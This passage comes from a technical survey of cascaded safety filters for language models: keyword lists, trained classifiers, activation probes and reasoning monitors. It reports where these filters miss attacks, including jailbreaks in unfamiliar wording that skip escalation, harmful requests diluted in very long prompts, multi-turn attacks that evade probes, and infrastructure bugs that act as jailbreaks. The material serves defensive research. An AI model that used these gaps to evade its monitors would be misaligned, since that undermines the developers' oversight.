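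Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless examples. A large language model given written instructions scored best on these examples, with an F1 of 0.96. F1 is an average of precision and sensitivity that is pulled towards the lower one. A much smaller classifier scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on all of the training data, so they ran the small classifier on everything and tried two additions to it.

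The first approach removed a document if either the classifier or the list of names flagged it. This brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents that the list flagged. The second approach had the large model check what the small classifier flagged. Models trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data, so the filter failed at its main task.

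Chen and colleagues suggest that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones in their test. If so, the filter that looked best in testing was releasing documents that mattered. A developer who relied on the F1 scores would have chosen the worst of the three filters.

Chen and colleagues settled on the small classifier alone. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because random guessing would score 25% and the model lost a third of its lead over guessing. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed between 40% and 50% of the lead on questions with four visible answers. The two projects used different models and question sets, so the comparison doesn't show that starting with keywords works better.

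### When confident misses skip the later stages

A cascade can also begin with rules. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests a three-stage cascade for detecting jailbreak prompts. The first stage is a set of fixed patterns, the second is a small classifier that runs on CPUs, and the third is a larger neural network that runs on GPUs, which cost more to rent.

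The small classifier gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1. The cascade blocks prompts that score above 0.65 and clears those below 0.35. It sends the rest, which are uncertain, to the larger network.

To test the cascade on unfamiliar attacks, the researchers trained the small classifier on prompts from four public collections and took the test prompts from five others. The test set had 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts.

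| Stage | Additional attacks caught | Attacks still missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | 1 | 3,195 |
| Small classifier | 888 | 2,307 |
| Larger network | 397 | 1,910 |

The full cascade had a sensitivity of only 40%. The larger network on its own caught 97.5% of the same attacks, which means it would have missed about 80. It caught fewer inside the cascade because only 20.3% of the prompts reached it.

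The small classifier weighs words and phrases that were common in its training examples and gives almost no weight to vocabulary that was not in them. An attack in unfamiliar words therefore gets a low score, as a prompt with no signs of an attack would, and the cascade clears it without the second look that a middling score would prompt.

Majhi and colleagues write that all 2,307 attacks left after the second stage had skipped the larger network in this way. That can't be right, because the network caught 397 of them. About 670 prompts reached the network, and it caught at least 397 attacks among them, so it wrongly cleared at most about 270. At least 1,640 of the 1,910 missed attacks, or 86%, must therefore have skipped it.

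The comparison may favor the larger network. Majhi and colleagues seem to have trained it on a mixture of all nine collections, including the five in this test, while the small classifier was trained on only four. Some of the larger network's 97.5% may come from having seen similar prompts. Even so, the main problem with the cascade is still that a later stage can't correct an error it never receives.

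Widening the band of uncertain scores helps a little. The cascade's F1 on these attacks was 0.478 when the researchers escalated only scores between 0.45 and 0.55, and 0.573 with the wider band. But a wider band sends more harmless prompts to the more compute-intensive stage and still misses attacks with very low scores. The researchers also suggest escalating more readily when a prompt contains many unfamiliar words or phrases. Such a rule would do the first of the three jobs, triggering review in a way that doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence.

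The fixed patterns made the cascade faster by settling about 18% of prompts from familiar collections before they reached the small classifier. But F1 fell from 0.968 for the small classifier alone to 0.909 with the patterns in front. The patterns must have blocked harmless prompts, cleared attacks or both. It is unclear which, because the researchers kept only each stage's share of the traffic for this test, not counts of what it blocked and allowed.

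### Finding the stage that lost each case

A developer can find where a cascade loses harmful cases by tracing known ones through it and recording the first stage that drops each one. Wu and Liu did this with 4,199 words from their dictionary. The last column of the table estimates how many words the pipeline would have found if a given stage had lost none, assuming later stages kept the additional words at the same rate as the others.

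| Stage | Words entering | Lost here | Share kept | Found if this stage lost none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the most frequent character strings | 4,199 | 2,455 | 41.5% | 1,695 |
| Remove older dictionary words and loosely linked strings | 1,744 | 518 | 70.3% | 1,001 |
| Language model checks the word's structure | 1,226 | 28 | 97.7% | 720 |
| Exclusion rules | 1,198 | 24 | 98.0% | 718 |
| Language model judges whether the word is new | 1,174 | 470 | 60.0% | 1,174 |

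The pipeline found 704 of the words, or 16.8%, which matches the product of the five shares. The first stage caused 70% of the losses, because most of the missing words were too rare or too long for it to collect. A developer who knew only the total might have blamed the language model instead, since its task seems the hardest.

When a developer fixes a stage, the final result gains only the rescued cases that later stages also keep. The first stage lost 2,455 words, but a perfect first stage would add only about 990 to the final result, because later stages would lose the rest. Fixing the last stage would regain all 470 of the words it lost. The words rescued at the first stage may be harder for later stages than the words that got through before, in which case the estimate of 990 is too high.

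The known cases used for testing must come from outside the cascade. Wu and Liu used a published dictionary, so their test could reveal what the first stage missed. If a misuse team tests only on exchanges that its own filters flagged, the first stage will appear to miss nothing, just as the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* could not miss the web documents in its second test.

It also helps to run every stage on every known case, including those that an earlier stage dropped. The usual record shows only where a case was lost. The additional runs show whether a later stage would have caught it, which helps in deciding whether to improve the earlier stage or escalate more cases to the later one. In Majhi and colleagues' test, the larger network's results on the full set of attacks showed that it could have caught most of the missed attacks.

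## Trained first screens and the data they learn from

A developer can replace the keyword list at the front of a cascade with a trained classifier, which can also flag dangerous requests that contain none of the listed terms. Its flags only escalate an exchange, so the classifier can raise many false alarms as long as it misses almost no harmful requests.

A first screen has an easier task than a filter that blocks users, because it doesn't have to tell an attacker's question from a virologist's. It can escalate both, as long as it separates them from recipes, essays and spreadsheets. Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold in their first two-stage system low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. At that rate, the first screen in the running example would escalate a million exchanges a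 day to find 100 harmful ones.

Even this easier task requires harmful examples to learn from, and developers have very few real ones.

### The shortage of real cases

At the running example's prevalence, a team labelling exchanges at random would have to read about 100,000 to find one harmful case, and a classifier may need thousands of harmful cases to learn from.

In active learning, the current classifier helps choose which unlabelled examples people label next, so they spend less time on obviously harmless text. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's moderation system of the time, which included an active learning pipeline "to capture rare events". The system covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment.

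These categories are rare, but a large service will see some of them every day. Active learning is less useful for weapons misuse, because it can only find cases that are already in the traffic. It may also miss the cases that the current classifier confidently scores as harmless, which are the most important ones for training a first screen. A developer also can't wait for real attempts to accumulate before building the filter.

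### Writing examples from a list of rules

Anthropic had language models write the missing examples. The company's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), started with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the classifier should flag and the kinds it should leave alone. For chemical weapons, the harmful side covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless side includes high-school chemistry and the uses of common medications.

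They turned the list into training data in four steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, writes requests in every category on the list. It then writes both harmful and harmless responses to them.
2. Another prompted model removes examples in which the helpful-only model refused anyway.
3. Software makes altered copies of the remaining examples, for instance by translating or paraphrasing them or by adding known jailbreaks. The wording changes but the meaning doesn't, so the label still applies.
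4. The researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless text, which they collected from contractors rather than from users.

Researchers used examples generated from a written constitution to train language models as classifiers. If testing reveals a gap, the developer can add a line to the constitution and generate new examples, without collecting any by hand.

At a fixed false-positive rate, the classifiers caught more attacks as the researchers used larger models, more training data and more ways of altering examples. The best starting point was a model that had not been trained to refuse. Sharma and colleagues suggest that refusal training teaches a model a definition of harm that conflicts with the narrower one in the constitution. For example, the model might treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous.

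### Why harmless examples improve sensitivity

The harmless side of the constitution has three parts. The first is ordinary chemistry, and the second is everyday material unrelated to chemistry, such as gardening advice. The third is harmful material on other subjects, such as forging an identity card, which a chemical weapons filter should leave to other safeguards. Removing any of the three reduced performance.

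Sharma and colleagues report that including the harmless list, compared with removing it entirely, improved robustness to attacks by over 40%, even though all the classifiers they compared had trained on the same pool of ordinary text. Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful requests because the researchers set the threshold by how many harmless queries the classifier was allowed to flag. A classifier that has seen little ordinary chemistry is likely to give ordinary chemistry high scores. The developer then has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms down, and more harmful requests fall below it.

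Hard negatives are especially useful here, but only if their labels are right. Sharma and colleagues also had a language model invent attacks, and at first they trained classifiers on every attack that drew a harmful response. These classifiers flagged too many harmless prompts. Many of the attacks had drawn answers that didn't address the original question, so they mostly added noise. They then kept only the attacks whose answers contained much of what the helpful-only model would have said to the original question.

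They balanced these attacks with a similar number of harmless questions about the same dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The two sets made up less than 2% of the training data. The researchers left this material out of a later chemical weapons classifier because some of the supposedly harmless examples were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the boundary less clear.

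Synthetic examples can also differ from real traffic without anyone noticing. In the training-data study by Chen and colleagues, the filter that scored best on artificial documents did worst at its real task. Cunningham and colleagues list training data that better represents live traffic as one of the improvements still to make.

### What the first system achieved

Sharma and colleagues tested two main versions of their system. Both blocked content directly, so false alarms meant refusals rather than escalations.

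The first was a prototype that covered several kinds of weapon. The researchers invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but no attacker got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. That would be a high rate even for a first screen, because the second stage would have to run on nearly half of all exchanges.

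The second version covered only chemical weapons, used a smaller model and had a much longer harmless list. With the classifiers, the model blocked 95% of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, and compute use rose by 23.7%.

The two sets of results describe different systems. Human red-teamers attacked the prototype, which refused too often to be practical, while the later system with the low refusal rate faced automated attacks. The researchers also retrained the improved design on the prototype's subject matter, and its false positive rate was about 1.74%. This version resisted a sample of the red-teamers' prompts even better than the prototype had, but those prompts had been written to defeat the prototype.

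False alarms were also common on difficult science questions. The chemical weapons classifiers flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a widely used general exam, but 26% of those from a set written to challenge graduate-level experts. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones made them because of their limited ability in chemistry.

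### Screening for a topic or for misuse

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 begin with a small classifier that looks for high-risk topics, such as biology. That is a simpler task than detecting misuse itself, which Anthropic's first stage tries to do.

Screening for a topic largely avoids the shortage of positive examples. A developer can train a classifier to recognise biology using textbooks, research papers and students' questions, and needs few experts to label them. The definition of the topic also stays the same when the developer changes its mind about which parts of biology are dangerous.

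The drawback is that the filter escalates every biology student and doctor. The next stage has to separate them from the few people seeking a weapon, so it must be accurate and affordable to run at that volume. A misuse screen can escalate less. The probe in Anthropic's live test escalated about 5.5% of traffic. But a misuse screen with a very low threshold probably also flags much of the surrounding topic.

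The choice also affects how to read published figures. The 96.0% sensitivity of GPT-5's first filter applies to biology conversations in general. Its sensitivity to dangerous biology could be higher, since detailed weapons questions tend to be full of technical language, or lower, since people with something to hide have a reason to keep the subject vague. If the 96.0% did apply to harmful exchanges, the first filter alone would miss 4% of them, four times what a 99% sensitivity target allows for the whole cascade.

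A topic screen works less well when the topic is very common. A screen that tried to catch requests for cyberattacks by escalating everything related to code could send a large share of a service's traffic to the next stage.

### How an activation probe works

The first stage runs on all traffic, so it can use most of the cascade's computing even when the classifier is small. In the early two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much computing per input as the second, and the second examined about a tenth of the traffic. For every 1 unit of computing the first stage used, the second used about 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 units, so the first stage accounted for 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 77%, of the total.

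Cunningham and colleagues use an activation probe to reduce this computation. A language model processes text as tokens, and each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe reuses these activations, which the protected model already has to compute to write its answer.

**Scoring each token.** The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

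score at token t = W · (activations at token t) + b

Training sets the weights W and the constant b. The standard formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score) converts the probe's score into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A positive score gives a probability above 50%.

**Averaging over 16 tokens.** A filter that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. Sharma and colleagues found that responses in a sample of Claude traffic averaged about 607 tokens. If each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false spike, and one spike were enough for a flag, the filter would flag about 6% of harmless responses of that length. Cunningham and colleagues therefore train the probe on the average score of the latest 16 tokens, so that a flag requires consistent evidence across a phrase. In use, they replace this average with a running one that gives recent tokens more weight,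 because it requires storing only one number.

**Weighting the loss.** A loss function measures how wrong the probe is, and training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce that error. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the exchange as it unfolds. Two exchanges may begin with the same paragraph before one turns harmful. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that harmless paragraph.

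The solution is to give more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm:

loss = sum over tokens of (weight at t × error at t)

weight at t = exp(s_t ÷ τ) ÷ sum over all tokens k of exp(s_k ÷ τ)

Here s_t is the averaged score at token t, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. A softmax turns the scores into weights. Its parameter τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

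Suppose a response has four scored points, with averaged scores of −4, −4, 0 and 3. The formula gives about 95% of the weight to the last point and about 0.1% to each of the first two. The table compares the resulting loss with a plain average.

| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.19 | 0.09 |
| Harmless | 0.94 | 2.93 |

If the exchange is harmful, equal weights penalise the probe heavily for its low scores at the start, even though the text was still harmless. The softmax weights almost remove this penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the softmax weights triple the loss compared with equal weights, because the probe raised one confident false alarm. This matches how a blocking filter works, since a single flag stops the rest of the response.

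### Testing the probe

Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers tried to obtain information about weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. For a fair comparison, the researchers set every classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

The probe let through fewer successful attacks than the small language model previously used as the first stage, and it nearly matched the larger second-stage model. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. In a first screen, these false positives only increase the number of escalations, though they would be a serious drawback in a filter that blocks requests.

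They also removed or changed parts of the design to see what mattered:

- Without either the averaging or the softmax weights, the probe let through the most attacks. Each helped separately, and using both worked best.
- A window of about 16 tokens was best. Shorter and longer windows both did worse.
- Training on the highest score so far, a method from the 2025 system, did worse than the softmax weights.
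- Reading activations from all of the model's layers gave the lowest attack success rate, about 1.4%. Reading fewer layers was consistently worse.

The 1.4% would be about 100 of the 7,000 exchanges, but it may understate the share of harmful exchanges the probe missed, because some attempts may have failed when the model gave a useless answer. The test also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even if some harmful text had already appeared. But a first screen can use a much lower threshold than one that flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and should then miss fewer attacks.

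The reduction in computation is much clearer than the exact miss rate. In the researchers' worked example, a probe on a model with 46 layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe was also easy to train, since using more than about a quarter of the available examples brought no improvement.

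A probe may also make different mistakes from a text classifier. On the red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. All of them were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. This lower correlation supports using a probe alongside a text classifier, because shared errors can greatly increase false alarms in a cascade.

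### Where probes fail: very long prompts

For this analysis, Cunningham and colleagues cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens. Some users send far more, for instance when they paste an entire codebase. Kramár and colleagues tested probes for cyberattack requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, including on harmless prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. Their probes read activations from one layer in the middle of the model. The training mixture they list had only 3,175 prompts, almost all short, and 41 were attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

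The table shows how several designs did on long prompts and multi-turn conversations. The harmless conversations were hard negatives that discussed security without turning malicious.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
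| Attention probe, using highest token scores | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, and it missed nearly every long attack. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly affects the average. An attention probe learns to give more weight to the tokens that matter. This helps on shorter text, but hundreds of thousands of small weights can still add up to more than a few large ones.

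A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens solves the dilution problem but causes false positives on long prompts, where some harmless token is likely to score highly by chance. This probe flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

For their further experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that takes an attention-weighted average within each stretch of 10 tokens and uses the highest of these averages. Averaging over 10 tokens smooths out a single spike, and the window is still short enough that the rest of the prompt can't dilute a harmful request. The probe missed 3.0% of long attacks, compared with 87.9% for the ordinary attention probe, and raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless long prompts, even though it had never trained on a long prompt.

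Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked slightly better, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for all the long prompts didn't fit in the training hardware's memory, so the system had to keep moving data in and out.

The researchers also automated the search for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the best ones also relied on maximum scores. On the final test, the resulting design did about as well as the probe the researchers had designed themselves. Some of the apparent progress during the search was only random variation in the scores.

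Random variation also affects ordinary training. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that performed best on separate validation data. For a typical design, this lowered the weighted error by 0.3 percentage points compared with the median version. Switching from the simple-average design to the best design lowered it by 3.9 points, so a developer with limited time would gain more by working on the design first.

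### Where probes fail: long conversations

The new designs did much less for attacks that develop over several turns. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of them. The probe that missed only 2.7% also flagged 70.5% of the harmless conversations about security, so it had done little more than detect the topic. (The false positive rates for these conversations are all multiples of 1 in 61, so the test set probably contained only 61 of them, and differences of a few points mean little.)

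One likely reason is the small amount of training data, only 41 examples. The type of attack may matter too, since a short window can isolate a harmful request buried in a long document but is less suited to a conversation whose intent becomes clear only from several messages together. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can interpret the whole conversation, missed about half as many of these attacks as the selected probe.

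The miss rates in this study are higher than they would be in a screen tuned for sensitivity, because Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss when choosing thresholds. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but escalate more harmless prompts. Even so, the results fall well short of near-perfect sensitivity. The selected probe missed 8.6% of short, undisguised attacks. The researchers suspect that some labels were wrong but don't believe this explains most of the errors.

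### When the probe should ask for help

The study's two-threshold rule, described earlier, lets the probe decide the clearest cases and sends the rest to a language model. Kramár and colleagues also worked out how to choose the two thresholds for a given computing budget.

The method starts with the language model deciding every prompt, which is the most expensive arrangement, and sorts the prompts by probe score. It then reassigns prompts to the probe from both ends of the ranking, and the probe clears the lowest-scoring prompts and flags the highest-scoring ones. Each step takes prompts from whichever end adds less error per language model call saved. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe is right about a prompt that the language model gets wrong. The process continues until the remaining calls fit the budget.

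In one place, the paper reports that the arrangement with the lowest error used the language model on about 3% of prompts, which conflicts with the 8% mentioned earlier. The researchers estimate that a cascade could outperform Gemini 2.5 Flash used alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. They plotted these results by trying many thresholds on the test data, so the best point may look slightly better than it would on new traffic.

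The lower threshold matters most for sensitivity, because prompts that score below it never reach the language model. Most of the attacks that Majhi and colleagues' cascade missed scored below it. A developer can lower this threshold to send more prompts to the language model, but in Kramár and colleagues' tests, consulting the language model more often eventually raised the overall error. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks, the same share as the selected probe, so escalating an attack to Flash helps only if Flash recognises it.

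## Second stages that remove false alarms

The second stage of a cascade has to release nearly all of the harmless exchanges that reach it without releasing the few harmful ones. To do that, it needs more context, a more capable model or a different kind of evidence than the first stage had.

### What makes a release safer

More context helps when a passage looks dangerous only in isolation. A filter that reads only the response might flag a description of how a nerve agent affects the body, even though the prompt shows that a student asked about the antidote. The exchange filter that Cunningham and colleagues built reads both, and it refused 0.038% of live traffic, compared with 0.073% for the older pair of filters. The researchers ran their existing prompt classifier on the whole exchange, with no special training.

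A more capable second-stage model helps when the first stage raises false alarms because it lacks knowledge of the subject. Anthropic's smaller classifiers seem to have done this with difficult chemistry questions. But a larger model is not always better at the task, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on short attacks showed.

A second stage is less likely to repeat the first stage's mistakes if it uses a different kind of evidence, such as a probe of the model's activations. In computer security, a second stage can sometimes test whether a suspected attack works.

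The second stage can also fail for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could act as effective jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were. If the second stage times out or returns an unreadable answer, the safe default is to keep the first stage's flag.

### One exchange in Anthropic's cascade

Suppose a pharmacology student asks Claude how the antidote to nerve agent poisoning works, and Claude starts to explain which enzyme the poison blocks.

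In the first version of the cascade, a small language model scores the exchange as Claude writes. Its threshold is very low, so it escalates about 10% of all traffic, probably including the student's exchange. The second stage is a classifier about three times the size, which Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It reads the question and the answer so far. If it scores the exchange below its own threshold, Claude continues, and the student isn't told about the check.

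In the final version, a probe on Claude's activations replaces the small language model and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The Haiku classifier still examines the escalated exchanges, but it no longer decides alone. The system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For both scores, a positive value means a probability of harm above 50%. Suppose the probe gives the student's exchange +1 and the classifier gives it −4. The final score is 0.55 − 1.80 = −1.25, so the system releases the exchange if it flags only scores above 0.

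### Combining scores instead of overruling

If the second stage can overrule the first, the first stage's score only determines whether to escalate, so a score just above the threshold has the same effect as an extremely high one. Combining the scores from both stages lets the final decision take that difference into account.

The table shows three invented exchanges. It assumes that the probe escalates anything above −3 and that the system flags final scores above 0.

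| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | If the classifier can overrule | Combined score | If scores are combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question about an antidote | +1 | −4 | Release | −1.25 | Release |
| Harmful request that the classifier misjudges | +4 | −2 | Release | +1.30 | Flag |
| Harmful request that the probe misjudges | −2 | +1 | Flag | −0.65 | Release |

In the second row, combining the scores catches a request that the classifier would have released on its own. The higher the probe's score, the lower the classifier's score must be to clear an exchange. If the probe's score is +4, the classifier's must be below about −4.9. An attacker who fools only the classifier may therefore still fail.

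Combining the scores hurts in the third row, where the classifier was right but the probe's low score outweighed it. It improves sensitivity only if cases like the second row are more common than cases like the third. It also doesn't help when the probe scores a harmful exchange too low to escalate.

Cunningham and colleagues tested combinations of classifiers on their collection of red-teaming exchanges. The probe and the Haiku classifier together missed substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining two text classifiers brought only a modest improvement, even though that pair used more compute. They chose the weights that worked best on the test set itself, which slightly inflates the results. Equal weights did almost as well, so the exact weights probably matter little.

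The researchers attribute the difference to the lower correlation between the probe's scores and a text classifier's. The lower correlation is good evidence that the two miss different attacks, but weaker evidence about false alarms, because the researchers measured it on attempted attacks rather than on ordinary traffic. The two could miss different attacks and still both flag the same harmless virology homework.

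### Where the savings came from

Cunningham and colleagues compare the cost and refusal rate of four systems, setting the cost of the older pair of filters at 100%.

| System | Relative cost | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response filters | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange filter | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5% | 0.050% |

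The first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange filter, but most of the saving came from basing the second-stage classifier on a newer model with a more efficient pipeline, which cut compute threefold by itself. The cascade design contributed a further factor of about 1.8.

That cascade's savings were limited because its first stage was still a language model that ran on all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the cost.

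Using the probe as the first stage removes almost all of that 77%, which alone would lower the relative compute from 27.8% to about 6.4%. The probe also escalates 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which lowers the relative compute further to about 3.5%, the published figure.

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the second-stage classifier costs the same to run whichever model it protects.

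### How far refusals fell

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% under its original system to 0.05%. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals reported in the 2025 paper. It is based on only about 19 conversations, so chance alone could have moved it to 0.2% or 0.6%.

When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The final system cut refusals by about a third from that level. The larger drop from 0.38% reflects both the new architecture and every other change since the first paper, such as new thresholds and training data.

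The final system also refused more traffic than the cascade of two text classifiers, 0.050% compared with 0.036%. At 10 million exchanges a day, that is 5,000 refusals instead of 3,600. The probe greatly reduced the compute the system needs, but apparently did not reduce refusals. One possible reason is that the probe flags harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers do, and some of those false alarms remain when the second stage uses a combined score.

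Even these differences are uncertain. The paper describes the refusal rates in one place as coming from each system's first week on live traffic, but elsewhere it attributes the 0.050% to a month of shadow deployment, in which the system scored traffic without refusing anything. The systems ran at different times and seem to have protected different Claude models, so their users may have asked different things. The gap between 0.038% and 0.036% is too small to mean much.

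All of these figures are flag rates rather than false positive rates, and they are almost no help in estimating sensitivity. In the running example, the final system might flag 0.050% of traffic if it caught all 100 harmful exchanges and 0.049% if it missed them all.

### OpenAI's reasoning monitors

OpenAI uses a reasoning monitor as its second stage. *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* (Gülen, 2025) describes one that OpenAI introduced with o3 and o4-mini to detect prompts about biological and chemical threats. Nerdschalk, a technology website, reported that the monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in tests, after red-teamers spent about 1,000 hours flagging unsafe conversations.

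A later version has a more elaborate task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first decides whether content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning monitor decides where the model's response belongs in a taxonomy of threats. The main categories are:

- **Low-risk dual use:** educational or legitimate security work that someone could plausibly misuse.
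- **High-risk dual use:** more advanced work, such as complex exploitation techniques or large-scale scanning, that stops short of causing damage.
- **Harmful actions:** help with unauthorised or destructive acts against other people's systems, such as stealing credentials or deploying malware.

The category assigned to a response determines whether the user can see it. This suits a second stage behind a topic filter, because most of what that stage receives really is about cybersecurity. A single score for "dangerous cyber content" would give a penetration tester's question and a criminal's similar scores. With a taxonomy, the monitor can classify a response as sensitive and still release it. The developer can also permit a category for verified professionals and block it for everyone else.

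However, a taxonomy adds a new way to miss harm, because the user receives any harmful response that the monitor places in a permitted category. Only confusions between permitted and blocked categories affect sensitivity, and a single accuracy figure for the whole taxonomy would not separate them from other errors.

The GPT-5.4 card gives no sensitivity or precision for either stage. The best published figures are still the 83.8% sensitivity and 64.7% precision of GPT-5's biology monitor on its deliberately difficult test set. These figures aren't enough to work out how many false alarms the monitor cleared, because that also depends on the share of test cases that were harmful. The monitor flagged about 46% of the harmless cases if half of the test cases were harmful, but only about 5% if a tenth were.

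A monitor will naturally do better on conversations that red-teamers found and labelled than on attacks chosen because an earlier version missed them, so the earlier monitor's 98.7% does not mean that OpenAI's monitors got worse. That figure also has little value without a false positive rate, since a monitor that blocked everything would score 100%.

### Policies in plain language

OpenAI has released two open-weight reasoning monitors. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that a developer gives the monitor a policy and the content to check, and the monitor reasons from the policy to a label. The developer can read the reasoning and choose how much reasoning the monitor does.

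A developer usually has to collect new examples and retrain an ordinary classifier to change what it flags, but can change what a reasoning monitor flags by editing its policy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* says this takes hours instead of weeks. This is especially useful for false alarms. If the monitor keeps flagging vaccine research, the developer can add a sentence explaining when vaccine research is acceptable. That sentence carries the same danger as an exclusion rule, though, and needs the same checks before anyone relies on it.

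The flexibility doesn't come with better accuracy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an F1 of 82.9% for both models on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data, which would mean missing about one harmful case in six if precision and sensitivity were equal. On ToxicChat, another public moderation set, the larger model scored 79.3% and the smaller one 79.9%. Both test sets concern everyday moderation rather than weapons, so the miss rate for weapons could be quite different. OpenAI warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

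The monitors are much less accurate when they have to apply several policies at once. Maginative reports that on OpenAI's internal test of this, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was right 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%. A developer who needs high sensitivity for one kind of weapon would probably do better to give the monitor one narrow policy than all of the company's policies.

Reasoning also takes computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. This figure is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 1%, which covers one weapons filter on one text model, because OpenAI's monitors also check generated images and videos step by step.

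### Activation classifiers in GPT-5.6

OpenAI has since added classifiers that read the protected model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says these classifiers run on Sol and Terra, the two more capable of the family's three models, and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is generating it.

According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, the system pauses the answer when the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, and a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it resume. If this is accurate, a false alarm at the first stage delays the answer briefly, and no harmful text appears while the second stage is working.

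OpenAI says that its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. "Potentially harmful" probably includes a good deal of ambiguous or harmless work. If it covered only truly harmful activity, and traffic stayed similar, sensitivity would have risen roughly tenfold, which is possible only if the earlier safeguards caught at most about a tenth of that activity. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can get in the way of harmless users, and it lets people in ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

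### Releasing only when two checks agree

A developer can more safely clear exchanges that the first stage escalated by requiring two different checks to agree that an exchange is harmless. If either disagrees, the exchange goes to a more careful reviewer. Engineers call this an agreement gate. Because it applies the either-may-flag rule after escalation, the rule's many additional flags lead to more review instead of more refusals.

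Suppose each check would clear 90% of the escalated harmless exchanges and wrongly clear 1% of the harmful ones. If their errors are independent, the gate releases 81% of the harmless exchanges and 0.01% of the harmful ones. In the running example, it releases about 405,000 of the 500,000 harmless exchanges and sends about 95,000 to the reviewer. But if both checks wrongly clear the same harmful exchanges, the gate releases 1% of them, so the second check adds no protection.

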